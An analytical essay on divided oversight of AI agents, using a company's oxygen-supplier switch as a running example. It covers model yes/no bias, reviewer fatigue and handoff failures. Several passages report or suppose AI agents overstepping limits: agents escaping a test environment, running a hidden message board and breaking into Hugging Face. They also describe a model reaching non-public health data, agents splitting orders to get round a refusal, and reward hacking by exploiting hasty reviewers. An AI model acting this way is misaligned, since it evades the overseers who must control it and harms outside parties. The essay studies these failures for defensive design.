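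Two larger experiments, with 474 and 491 participants, confirmed this preference for inaction and found that most of the models, unlike people, were also biased toward answering "no" however the question was worded. 404 Media gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model with this bias answers "no" when asked whether to leave the call and help, and "no" again when asked whether to stay on the call. Cheung and colleagues traced both biases to the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot, because a version of Llama 3.1 without that training didn't have them.

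Either bias could decide the oxygen case for reasons unrelated to the clinic. A model biased towards inaction would keep the clinic supplied if the old contract renews automatically, but cut it off if the contract lapses unless renewed. A monitor biased towards answering "no" would block the switch if it were instructed to answer "Is this acceptable?" but allow it if it were instructed to answer "Does this wrong anybody?"

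Newer models have different versions of the problem. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put 20 dilemmas to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 1.35 million trials. Let p₁ be the probability that a model endorses an action when endorsing it means answering "yes" ("do you approve?"), and p₂ the probability when endorsing it means answering "no" ("do you oppose?"). Then

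stance = p₁ + p₂ − 1, and bias = p₁ − p₂.

A model that firmly favours the action has a stance of 1 and a bias of 0. A model that answers "no" to everything has p₁ = 0 and p₂ = 1, which gives it a stance of 0 and a bias of −1, so its answers provide no information about the dilemma.

With extended reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91. By also swapping the order of "yes" and "no", Huang split this into −0.70 for the word itself and −0.21 for its position. GPT-5.6 Luna had a bias of only −0.08, but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, it had a bias of +0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. A company that tested Luna only by asking each question both ways would have missed this. All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting had at least one measurable bias, although Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning had only small ones.

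The same study found that the models' positions stayed fairly stable across different wordings when they rated actions on numerical scales. When they wrote their decision in their own words and another model classified it, the results closely matched the ratings (a median correlation of 0.87). A company can therefore avoid much of the problem simply by letting a monitor write out its verdict instead of asking for a yes or no, although the monitor's underlying view may still be a bad one.

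Other influences are harder to classify as errors. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that nearly all of 22 models changed their judgements when a case emphasised consequences, carried more emotion or involved a closer relationship. The same changes affect people's judgements, and some of these influences may be proper, since many people think they owe more to a friend than to a stranger. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials with nine models and found significant bias over protected attributes in all of them, which is much harder to defend. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that choosing which biases to remove from a model is itself an ethical decision.

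### How far people agree with one another

Human judgement would be a better standard if people agreed more. The best large-scale evidence is indirect, because it comes from content moderators, who judge comments rather than the actions of agents. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examines 4.3 million moderation actions in 24 Reddit communities, most of them political or controversial. About one action in seven (13.5%) belonged to a disputed case, meaning one where at least two moderators took conflicting actions. Real disagreement may be more common, because a comment that only one moderator reviewed counts as undisputed.

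Many of these disputes had nothing to do with ethics. In 87% of the disputed sequences, a bot acted first and a person acted last, usually to restore a comment that the bot had removed. One keyword filter for racism removed a joke about winter body fat because it contained the word "europoor". Yet cases involving only human moderators made up 54% of disputed actions, so the share of disputes that reflects human disagreement depends heavily on whether one counts sequences or actions.

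Moderators seldom argued over spam or formatting. Trolling, where the author's intent is hard to read, made up almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones, and cases about suicide appeared almost only among the disputed ones. When one moderator reversed another's decision, the one who reversed it had on average 51 more days of experience. Alipour and colleagues think this shows experts correcting novices, but it could equally mean that newcomers rarely dare to overrule more experienced moderators.

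Alipour and colleagues also gave six language models each community's rules and asked them whether to approve or remove a comment. The best model, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 on cases that people had decided without dispute and about 0.51 on cases where people had disagreed. Random guessing would score about 0.5. The models were fairly small or already dated, but a stronger one might not do much better, because the answer key for a disputed case is the last action anyone took. A model that agreed with the overruled moderator would be marked wrong.

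People can also disagree because they have different roles. In *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, Barnoy (2026) compared decisions about ten real comments from AOL's website, covering violence, hate speech, personal attacks, sexual content and the exposure of private information. The moderation company OpenWeb supplied the data and ran the survey of users.

| | Share of comments published | Agreement with users |
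|---|---|---|
| **Platform's AI system** | 70% | 64.7% |
| **Paid professional moderators** | 50% | 54.3% |
| **863 registered users** | 66% | – |

The users' decisions look closer to the AI system's than to the professionals', but much of the gap is because the users and the AI were both lenient. If users had published comments at random at their usual rate, they would still have agreed with the AI 56% of the time and with the professionals 50%. The AI's decisions were also provisional, since a professional checked each comment afterwards. The AI and the professionals disagreed on four of the ten comments, including both examples of hate speech.

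The users' reasons are more informative than the percentages. In about 35% of their decisions to leave a comment up, they agreed that it was toxic but didn't think it was bad enough to remove. So people can agree on what is wrong with an action but disagree on what to do about it. In the oxygen case, the finance director and the clinic's doctor might both regret the clinic's loss but disagree on whether preventing it is worth giving up the 12% discount. The company's choice of reviewer therefore also determines how serious a harm must be before the reviewer acts to prevent it.

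### Legitimate and answerable

The claim about legitimacy doesn't depend on knowing the correct answer, but it doesn't automatically favour the purchasing manager. Barnoy summarises research in which people accept moderation decisions more readily when they have had a say, been treated respectfully and neutrally, and heard the reasons. A manager who decides alone gives the clinic none of this. An AI system could at least write to the clinic, ask how it would cope and explain the decision. Legitimacy is therefore a more direct argument for a fair procedure than for a human reviewer.

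There is still good reason to hesitate before handing the decision to a model, because the company did not choose the model's moral outlook and may not notice when it changes. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian (more inclined to maximise total benefit) from one version to the next. Such an update could change the way many companies treat their smaller neighbours in the same week, without any of them having discussed it. A manager's views can change too, but colleagues can argue with the manager, and the effects stay within one company.

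The claim about answerability concerns another property. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the ability to produce appropriate moral judgements from a stronger moral competence that includes motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Current models may have some of the weaker ability, but they lack the stronger kind. A good verdict from a model therefore doesn't settle who will answer for it. The person responsible need not decide each case, as with the director who answers for everything the agents do. But a dilemma has no answer that everyone accepts, so that person has to give the clinic reasons and be willing to reconsider. This is awkward if they first heard of the case when the clinic complained.

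### Noticing that there is a dilemma

Moral sensitivity is the ability to pick out the morally relevant facts in a situation. Most tests of moral judgement require little of it, because a typical test case leaves out irrelevant details, includes a word such as "steal" and ends with a question about what is right.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, compared six models with lay people on two sets of cases. One consisted of twelve dilemmas from published research. The other consisted of twelve new cases, with morally loaded words taken out and irrelevant details mixed in. Nearly 1,200 raters judged pairs of answers without being experts in ethics themselves. The researchers turned these comparisons into a score β for each model, with the lay answers set at zero. A model with score β should beat the lay answer in a share 1/(1 + e^(−β)) of comparisons. On identifying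 the relevant facts, this gives:

| Model | Published dilemmas | New, cluttered cases |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | Wins 58% | No clear difference |
| **o1** | Wins 56% | No clear difference |
| **DeepSeek V3** | Wins 54% | Wins 47% |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | Wins 53% | Wins 41% |
| **Gemini 1.5 Flash** | No clear difference | Wins 45% |
| **Llama 3.3** | No clear difference | No clear difference |

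The drop is real but modest, and clutter may not be its only cause. The models may have seen the published dilemmas in training, so novelty could explain part of the drop. The researchers also picked the best of several human answers for each case, which overstates how well an average lay person would do. Professional philosophers did no better than lay people. Training in moral philosophy may not help people notice what matters, or lay raters may not recognise when it has helped.

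The same group reached a more optimistic conclusion in a follow-up, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026). They generated 1,000 cases and asked eight newer models to list the morally relevant features of each, then asked again with an unrelated story, irrelevant details or an old chat added as a distraction. Software measured how similar the two lists were in meaning. Average similarity ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. A much weaker model often scored about as low as the unrelated cases, so the measure can detect failure.

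High similarity shows that a model is stable, but not that it is right, as Kilov and colleagues acknowledge. A model that omitted the same fact both times would score perfectly. The average can also hide the loss of one decisive fact. Suppose the distraction makes a model omit one of the ten features it had listed for a case. If the other nine each score 0.86 and the omitted one scores 0.60, the average is still 0.83.

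The choice of cases matters even more for the railing company. The 2026 study favoured cases that scored highest on a dictionary of moral words, while the 2025 study removed such words. The newer models may therefore be good at finding moral features in text that already sounds moral. A purchase record that lists a supplier, a quantity and a price 12% below the current one contains no moral language. Both studies also gave the models a written description of each case and asked them to look for moral features. An agent renewing a contract gets neither the description nor the instruction, and a driver may be the only person who knows that the clinic depends on the truck.

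A monitor that fails to notice sends nothing to the reviewer, so the reviewer's skill makes no difference to that case. Let s be the share of dilemmas that the monitor notices, q the share of those that the reviewer handles acceptably (by whatever standard the company adopts), and d the share of unnoticed dilemmas that turn out acceptably by luck. The overall share that turns out acceptably is

sq + (1 − s)d.

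Suppose, with invented figures, that the monitor flags 10% of dilemmas, the reviewer handles 70% of those acceptably, and half of the unflagged ones turn out acceptably. Then 52% of all dilemmas turn out acceptably. Replacing the reviewer with one who handles 90% of flagged dilemmas acceptably raises that to 54%. Keeping the original reviewer and getting the monitor to flag half of all dilemmas raises it to 60%.

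The failure is also hard to see from inside the company, because the queue is empty whether the monitor misses every dilemma or the company never faces one. An unpaid supplier will send a reminder, but the clinic may not know why its deliveries stopped or whom to call. A published contact for outsiders would let the company learn about such cases without relying on the monitor.

Since models do reasonably well when prompted to look for ethical dilemmas, the company could also have its monitor check who outside the company relies on a supply contract before that contract ends. The monitor would need delivery records as well as prices. Running the same check on all 10,000 daily actions would probably produce many far-fetched concerns, but contracts end rarely enough for a person to read the results.

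### Instead of one person deciding alone

After a dilemma reaches a person, the company might still want more than one opinion, and a panel is the simplest way to get it. If a question has a right answer and each of three members independently finds it 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time. In a real dilemma, however, a vote mostly measures opinion among potential reviewers. Suppose 60% of them would keep the clinic's supplier. If the company picks reviewers at random for each case, two identical cases get opposite verdicts 48% of the time with single reviewers, 46% with panels of three and 39% with panels of nine, which is a small improvement for eight extra reviewers.

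The calculation assumes that members vote without talking, but discussion is the main reason to have a panel. One member may know about the clinic when the others don't. A two-to-one vote also shows the company that its policy is unsettled, which a single confident manager's decision would not. *Power Echoes* (2026) reviews research on how human moderators' politics, background and workload affect their decisions, and notes that moderators are not neutral. A mixed panel at least makes it less likely that one person's leanings will decide every case.

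A standing ethics committee, like those in many hospitals, can include outsiders and hear from the clinic before it decides. Its independence is doubtful if the company appoints its members and chooses which cases they see. A committee that applies its own charter would have the same problem. Fixed terms for members and a right for outsiders to bring cases would help, though the company could still close the committee if it disliked the advice. Slowness is easier to deal with, because the company can keep buying from the old supplier while the committee meets, losing about a month of the discount. The result for philosophers in the 2025 study by Kilov and colleagues suggests choosing members for their knowledge of the people affected, though answers from nine philosophers are weak evidence.

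Neither arrangement needs to start from scratch each time. Alipour and colleagues point out that disputes help online communities set precedents and reshape their norms. The railing company could turn its decision about the clinic into a rule, such as "check whether a health provider depends on a supply contract before ending it", and add it to the monitor's instructions. But *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) objects to writing moderation policies into a model's prompt because AI "can only look backward". The rule about health providers would miss a school that shares the company's heating-oil deliveries. A collection of one manager's rulings would also have the same defect as MedEthEx, because the monitor would learn to predict that manager.

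Both problems are smaller if the company uses precedents only to send cases to a person, never to decide them. A rule that is too broad then takes only a few minutes of someone's time, so the company can write "any outsider" instead of "a health provider". If the company also records the reasons for each precedent, later reviewers can tell when those reasons no longer apply.

Finally, a model can set out the arguments and leave the decision to a person. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes scholars who want such systems to help people reflect instead of acting as moral authorities. This would use the models' evident skill at explaining moral views without relying on their verdicts, which *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* warns can change between runs. The manager would receive the case for switching,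 the case for staying and a list of facts to check.

The danger is that the model ends up making the decision even when a person is meant to. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, ChatGPT argued both for and against sacrificing one life to save five, depending on how the researchers worded the question. They showed one of the two arguments to each person in a large sample of Americans, then analysed the 767 who could correctly identify both the advice and its source. Even these attentive readers' judgements shifted towards the advice they had seen. Automation bias would make the effect stronger for a busy manager.

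The ChatGPT study tested one-sided advice, but a company can require the model to present both sides without a recommendation. It can also have the manager write down an opinion before reading the arguments, as the doctors did in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, and vary which side comes first to check whether the order affects the verdicts. These precautions don't reveal arguments the model leaves out, so the manager would do better to call the clinic to find those.

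## Where do handoffs between monitors and reviewers fail?

Suppose the railing company's monitor finds the clinic in the delivery records and flags the switch to the cheaper oxygen. The clinic could still lose its deliveries. To prevent that, someone has to open the alert, learn from it that the switch affects a clinic, do so before the old contract lapses on Friday, think about the case, have the authority to refuse the switch, and get the refusal to every agent that buys oxygen. If each of these six steps works 90% of the time, independently of the others, all six work only 53% of the time.

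### The alert goes unnoticed

The alert joins about 200 others that day. If alerts arrive faster than the purchasing manager can read them, this one may sit in the queue. Srikumar and Nguyen report that overloaded security analysts routinely miss critical signals. Mitchell and colleagues want companies to track how reviewers' acceptance rates change as the reviewers tire. They take this idea from a 2017 study of alert fatigue among users of a clinical decision support system. This evidence is indirect and doesn't include a miss rate for people who review AI agents.

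Ranking the queue gets the important alerts opened first, but the manager also has to recognise them. People tend to overlook a target more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Signal detection theory, a standard model of such decisions, shows how this can happen even to a reviewer who is wide awake. Suppose each case gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. Impressions of harmless cases average 0, impressions of harmful ones average 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. If b is the share of harmful cases in the queue, a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should refuse a case when the impression exceeds

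1 + ½ ln((1 − b)/b).

If half the cases are harmful, this reviewer misses 16% of the harmful ones. If one in twenty-three is harmful, as in the company's queue, the same reviewer misses 71%. The reviewer is just as able to spot harm and tries just as hard, but has learned that suspicious-looking cases usually turn out to be fine, and so demands stronger evidence before refusing one.

That policy makes sense only if a missed harm is no worse than a wrong refusal. If the company could persuade its reviewers to treat a miss as 22 times worse, the model's miss rate would return to 16%, but reviewers would find that instruction hard to follow.

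Planting test cases raises the share of harmful cases in the queue. If the company adds 41 harmful cases to a day's 209 alerts, 50 of the 250 are harmful and the miss rate in the model falls to 38%. But the reviewer reads about a fifth more cases and wrongly refuses about nine harmless ones a day instead of one. Real reviewers may adjust less neatly than the modeled one.

Planted cases also measure how often a reviewer misses problems. Mitchell and colleagues, who call them canaries, suggest that a missed one could trigger a break, a rotation to other work or retraining. The measurement is rough, since a reviewer who misses 8 of 40 planted cases might have a true miss rate anywhere from about 10% to 35%. The software also has to block a planted payment if the reviewer approves it. For dilemmas, a planted case can test whether the manager noticed that a clinic was involved, but not whether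 they then decided well.

### The summary leaves out the clinic

The manager receives a one-line alert about oxygen, listing a change to an approved supplier and a 12% drop in price. The monitor had information about the clinic, but the alert leaves it out because the form has no field for outsiders.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that few users read or understand permission screens, and that approval requests from agents have the same weakness. They also have a new one, because the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. For the oxygen contract, that information is in the delivery records.

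*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents that work on files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, including some of the same reports, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. The reports only cover cases in which something went wrong, so they can't show how often an uninformative request leads to harm. But they suggest that the two problems reinforce each other, because people who can't learn anything from the requests have little reason to keep reading them.

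Showing reviewers everything doesn't solve the problem either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, concludes that more transparency doesn't always make oversight easier. Mitchell and colleagues add that explanations can be wrong and can anchor reviewers before they form their own opinion.

A better alert would first tell the manager what will change, which outsiders it affects and whether the company can undo it. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission requests show whether an action can be undone. The delivery records and the agent's full log could be one click away. The best evidence for reporting consequences is Wu and colleagues' test of Caper, in which short reports of what a command had changed nearly eliminated wrong blocks. But the reviewer in that test was a language model, and people may benefit less.

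Making the full context available only helps if reviewers ask for it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviewers request more information when the stakes rise, and comparing agents' summaries with the raw logs. The comparison would show the company whether its one-line alerts regularly omit details like the clinic.

### The answer arrives after the harm

A refusal is useful only if it arrives before the action takes effect. The total delay is

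T = t(monitor) + t(queue) + t(review) + t(return),

and the handoff fails whenever T is longer than the time until the harm. Suppose the doubtful invoice will settle in two hours. The monitor takes 30 minutes to flag it, the alert waits 70 minutes, the clerk spends 5 minutes on it, and the refusal takes 20 minutes to get back to the payment software. Everyone has worked at a reasonable pace, and the money leaves five minutes before the refusal arrives.

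The first delay in this example is realistic, since OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents can take up to 30 minutes after an interaction ends, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. At Meta in March 2026, an employee followed an internal agent's bad advice and exposed sensitive data for nearly two hours, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471*, which relies on press reports.

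Holding the payment until somebody answers removes the problem but delays legitimate payments too. To decide which actions need a hold, the company has to know T, which it may not be able to work out from the individual teams' figures. It could measure T by planting a case and timing it from the agent's action until the refusal takes effect. The oxygen contract doesn't lapse for days, so a slow review is fine as long as it happens before Friday.

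### The reviewer approves by habit

Approval fatigue and automation bias both lead reviewers to approve requests carelessly, but they have different causes. Fatigue grows with the number of requests, while automation bias comes from the automated recommendation and can affect even the first review of the day. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described fatigue, saying they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped review when short of time.

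Dividing the work may add a third cause, because the manager knows that a monitor has already checked the agents and may assume that it would have blocked anything really bad. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) has a result that fits this explanation. Under ordinary approval, participants approved 96 of 238 requests for actions that went beyond what the agent was supposed to do (40.3%). Participants whose own written policies had first sorted the actions approved 133 of the 199 such requests that still reached them (66.8%).

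The comparison is exploratory, and the second group judged only the actions that their policies sent to them. The groups may therefore have differed because their members held different views or saw a different mix of cases, rather than because the filter made the second group complacent. Even the lower figure is discouraging for a company that sees the human reviewer as its final safeguard.

One common proposal is to ask reviewers for fewer, larger decisions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all the changes together, so that the reviewer can see how they relate. The purchasing manager might review the month's supplier changes in one sitting instead of approving each order. This would save time and let the manager see that the company was leaving its old oxygen supplier, which wouldn't be clear from any single order. But a wrong digit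 in one account number is easier to miss in a batch, so ordinary software should still check the account numbers.

Another option is to make approval slightly harder. The system could ask for the manager's view before showing the agent's recommendation, or ask what assumption the approval rests on. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that such measures can reduce overreliance on AI advice. According to Mitchell and colleagues, early evidence suggests that users may dislike the systems that reduce it most. Staff who can choose their review software are therefore likely to choose a less effective kind.

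Companies can also check review records for signs that a reviewer is approving cases out of habit. If reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or complicated cases take no longer than simple ones, the reviewer may have stopped reading. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people adapt to whatever a company measures. A reviewer who knows about the timer can open a case, wait, and then approve it without reading it. It is harder to pass planted cases this way.

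Breaks and rotation require no measurement, and they work even when the reviewer is too tired to notice being tired, which is an advantage over training people to watch their own attention. The fall in radiologists' accuracy over a morning indirectly supports using them. But rotation has a drawback for dilemmas, because a replacement from the finance department may never have heard of the clinic.

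### The reviewer lacks the knowledge or the authority

Bainbridge's irony of automation is worst when oversight is divided, because people are left with the unusual cases, which need the most practice. At the railing company, a manager who used to negotiate the gas contract every year would have talked to the supplier about delivery routes and probably heard about the clinic. After AI agents have handled purchasing for two years, the manager may know how to read an alert but not know much about oxygen.

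*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) gives the best description of how this works with AI agents. It draws on interviews of about an hour each with 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of them used agents daily, and thirteen had programmed for at least seven years. They mostly oversaw the agent before and after its work, by setting limits, planning with it and reviewing the result, and they rarely watched it while it worked.

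One developer read and approved every line of serious software. Faced with more code than they could comfortably read, however, many participants used shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the agent's output and explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when the subject was new to them.

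The last of these is the most worrying for a handoff because it reduces scrutiny where the reviewer knows least. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when the answers matched, which is weak reassurance if both agents tend to miss the same problems.

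Several participants also had trouble understanding code they hadn't written, even when they wanted only a small change. And when an agent fixed a mistake, they felt obliged to review everything again in case it had changed something else. Refusing therefore creates more work for reviewers than approving does, which gives them a strong reason to approve.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems fair. Their study shows that experienced people take these shortcuts, but it doesn't measure how often the shortcuts let harm through. Twelve of the seventeen participants worked at Microsoft, which employs the researchers and sells a coding agent. Participants mostly gave agents small tasks, and agents have changed a great deal since the summer of 2025.

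Mitchell and colleagues make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They draw repeatedly on the developer study, and Samir Passi is an author of both papers, so the two are not independent evidence. Some of their other evidence is not about oversight, such as a preliminary finding of lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The claim is plausible given decades of research on automation, but nobody has yet measured the same people's skills before and after a period of overseeing agents.

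Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers maintain their skills by regularly doing the underlying work without AI. The manager could negotiate one gas contract a year by hand. This would take a few days, but it would also keep the manager in touch with the people who know where the truck goes.

A reviewer who knows enough to judge an alert must also be free to refuse the agent's proposal. The manager who receives the oxygen alert may have a savings target, and the switch saves 12%. Mitchell and colleagues propose that nobody should oversee an agent if they benefit from the output they approve. This may be impractical in a small company, where almost everyone benefits from cheaper oxygen, but the company could at least exclude savings on flagged contracts from the manager's bonus.

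### OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment during internal tests of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, OpenAI published a technical report that records in unusual detail what its monitors and staff had detected.

| Date | What monitors or staff noticed | What followed |
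|---|---|---|
| **Late May** | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to | In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the board |
| **27 June** | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to the tests and the message board | On-call staff advised that the tests did not have to stop |
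| **5 July** | After an outage, an alert led responders to find that agents had taken control of an internal software service | Staff took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials; the tests resumed on 7 July |
| **16 July** | Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken into its systems on 11–13 July | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
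| **19–20 July** | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Responders stopped the tests and connected them with the break-in |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed and failed to act on, which are two different failures. The observation in late May apparently never reached the people who could have connected it with later events. The alert on 27 June reached people two weeks before the break-in, and they correctly traced the activity to its source but let the tests continue. That was a failure of judgement, or of the rules about when to stop, and a more sensitive monitor would not have prevented it.

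OpenAI reports that its current monitor of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but the company made this calculation itself, with hindsight, and an earlier alert had not been enough in June.

OpenAI's new rule for responding to alerts looks more promising. The company now expects teams that receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They may also end the experiment themselves, and OpenAI plans to clarify who decides on pauses. The rule would have favoured a pause on 27 June, because the responders had found that the alert was real. OpenAI has not yet shown how well staff follow the rule when a pause would delay an important test.

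Most of this account comes from the company whose staff made the decisions, though the security firm CrowdStrike helped to validate key findings. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining events between 26 June and 13 July. They focused on what the agents did, and the period they examined does not include the sighting in late May.

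The incident also offers some evidence for having a second, independent review. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found one of OpenAI's server names in its own investigation. Each company had evidence of part of the incident, and they connected the parts by comparing records. A second reviewer at OpenAI who read only the first reviewer's notes could not have made that connection.

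### Nobody answers

If the purchasing manager is on holiday, the system takes a default action. A safe default is easy to choose for OpenAI's tests, because stopping a test rarely hurts anyone. OpenAI is building software that would end a test if the people it alerts don't respond within a short time. The railing company needs its oxygen deliveries to continue, so its default would be to extend the old contract by a month.

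When a request is refused by default, the agent may find a way around the refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another path after someone denies a permission request. This is usually helpful, as when an agent that can't delete a folder moves it instead. But if the request to switch suppliers expires, an agent that still aims to get cheaper oxygen might place single orders with the rival, each below the $5,000 limit. The company should therefore record the refusal as applying to the purpose (changing the oxygen supplier) as well as to the particular request, and alert someone when an agent pursues the same purpose by another route.

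The company should also count how many cases end by default. If a third of them do, a fixed rule is deciding those cases instead of a human reviewer, regardless of the company's written policy. Mitchell and colleagues recommend shifts mainly so that overseers can rest, but shifts with a named deputy would also reduce the number of defaults because somebody would be there to answer.

### The verdict doesn't reach everyone

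Suppose the manager reads the alert in time, calls the clinic and refuses the switch. The refusal goes back to the agent that asked, and the manager's screen shows the case as closed. But a second agent, which places the monthly orders, never receives the refusal and keeps buying from the rival.

An approval can also fail when the software carries out a different action from the one the user approved. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research by Wang on this problem, called "approval laundering". For purchases, a fairly simple check can prevent it. The payment software can compare the supplier, account, amount and date with those in the approval, and refuse the payment if any has changed. The company could also store refusals where every purchasing agent's software must check for them before ordering oxygen.

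A verdict can also be too narrow. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI's staff fixed what the alert was about by dealing with the compromised service and the faults that had allowed the takeover. But the agents still had the habit of passing messages to one another, and on 8 July, the day after the tests resumed, agents started a new message board. Stopping the tests that led to the break-in would have required a broader verdict about the agents' behaviour.

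People outside the company may need the verdict most. On 18 June, an OpenAI model gained access to non-public statistics of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI learnt of this in August and told the government on 10 September by writing to a publicly available e-mail address. The message came 84 days after the model gained access and at least ten days after OpenAI found out.

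Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling the agency about the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he now thinks it is better to share even partial information. He also agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't written to it. OpenAI has since introduced immediate notification.

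The same reasoning applies to the clinic, which has even less chance of finding out for itself. The company should write to the clinic when the case opens, not when it closes, so that the clinic has time to look for another supplier. The clinic's reply may also contain the facts the manager needs.

### Hasty approvals become lessons

All these failures affect one case at a time. A slower one affects later cases, because many companies use their reviewers' decisions to improve their software. Suppose the railing company retrains its monitor every few months and treats each approved action as harmless. Some type of contract change is really harmful 5% of the time. A careful reviewer wrongly approves a fifth of the harmful cases, so the records show a harm rate of 4%. A hasty one wrongly approves two-thirds, close to the highest rate in the permission experiment, and the records show about 1.7%.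 (For simplicity, neither reviewer refuses any harmless cases.)

In the earlier example with costly blocks, the system sent an action to a person only if it had at least a 1.9% chance of harm. A monitor retrained on the careful reviewer's decisions still sends these contract changes to a person, while one retrained on the hasty reviewer's decisions allows them without review. Reviewers then no longer see such changes, so the records gain no refusals that could correct the monitor's estimate. The reviewer's queue gets shorter, and the company may take this as a sign that its agents are improving.

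*Let the Agent Do It?* describes how coding tools such as Copilot CLI and Codex let users choose between approving one action and granting permission for the session or longer. A tired user can click the broader option and, within seconds, remove every later request of that kind from review while the permission lasts. Precedents can have the same effect more slowly if the company lets an old approval decide new cases, instead of using it only to send them to a person.

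Agents may also learn from hasty approvals. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers train agents on users' approval, the agents could learn to write confident summaries, simplify plans and rarely interrupt, because tired people accept this. An agent might also learn which failures its overseer is unlikely to check for. This would be reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn a reward, in this case by exploiting the reviewer's lapses.

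Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and have not measured it in a working system. OpenAI has documented a related problem in one training task, where an agent that was supposed to recreate a program copied the hidden original instead and received a positive reward, which reinforced the behaviour. No tired reviewer was involved, as far as the report shows, but the training process rewarded the result regardless of how the agent had produced it, just as a hasty reviewer does.

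*Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and deadlines instead of what people want. Before training on approvals, a company can leave out those that took a few seconds and give less weight to those from reviewers who miss many planted cases. Mitchell and colleagues accept training on approvals only if someone audits them against an independent measure of oversight quality. The company can get such a measure by having a second person judge some of the approved cases without seeing the first verdict.

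However, the second reviewer has a harder job than the first. In the signal detection example, the first reviewer approves about 205 of the day's 209 alerts, including six harmful ones. Only 3% of the alerts the second reviewer sees are therefore harmful, and at that rate the model predicts that the second reviewer will miss about three-quarters of the harmful ones. The two reviewers could read every alert carefully and still let through more than half of the harmful actions.

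A second review works better if it differs from the first. The company could send a second reviewer the approvals that would do the most damage if they were wrong, mixed with planted cases so that the reviewer doesn't expect every file to be harmless. It could also ask the two reviewers different questions. For example, the first might decide whether to switch oxygen suppliers, while the second receives only the delivery records and lists everyone who would be worse off after a switch.

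## Does divided oversight reduce harm?

Whether divided oversight reduces harm depends on what it replaces and on who has the last word. Take the railing company's 10,000 daily actions again, ten of them harmful, with the same error rates as before: the monitor misses 10% of harmful actions and flags 2% of harmless ones, and the reviewers miss 20% and wrongly block 5%. If the monitor and the reviewers make their mistakes independently, four arrangements give quite different results:

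| Arrangement | Harmful actions stopped, of 10 | Harmless actions blocked, of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|
| **People review everything** | 8 | 500 |
| **The monitor blocks whatever it flags** | 9 | 200 |
| **The monitor flags and a person decides** | 7.2 | 10 |
| **Both check everything, and either can block** | 9.8 | 690 |

A reviewer who sees only flagged actions can release them but can't catch anything the monitor missed, so adding one lets more harm through than leaving the monitor to block on its own. But it also lets about 190 more harmless actions go ahead each day, which matters a great deal if some are oxygen orders.

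### What a convincing test would compare

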